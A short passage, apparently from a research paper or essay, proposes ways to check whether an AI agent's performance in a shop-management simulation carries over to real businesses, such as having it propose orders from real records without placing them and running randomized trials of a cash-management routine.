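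Smaller studies could test parts of the link sooner. An agent could read a real shop's records each week and propose orders without placing them. Evaluators would compare its demand forecasts with actual sales and check whether the models that forecast best in the simulation also forecast best on real data. If a monthly cash routine prevents bankruptcies in the simulation, evaluators could also randomly assign half of a group of real shops to adopt it. A rise in cash reserves at those shops would support the simulation's prediction for that routine, but not for the agent's other decisions.
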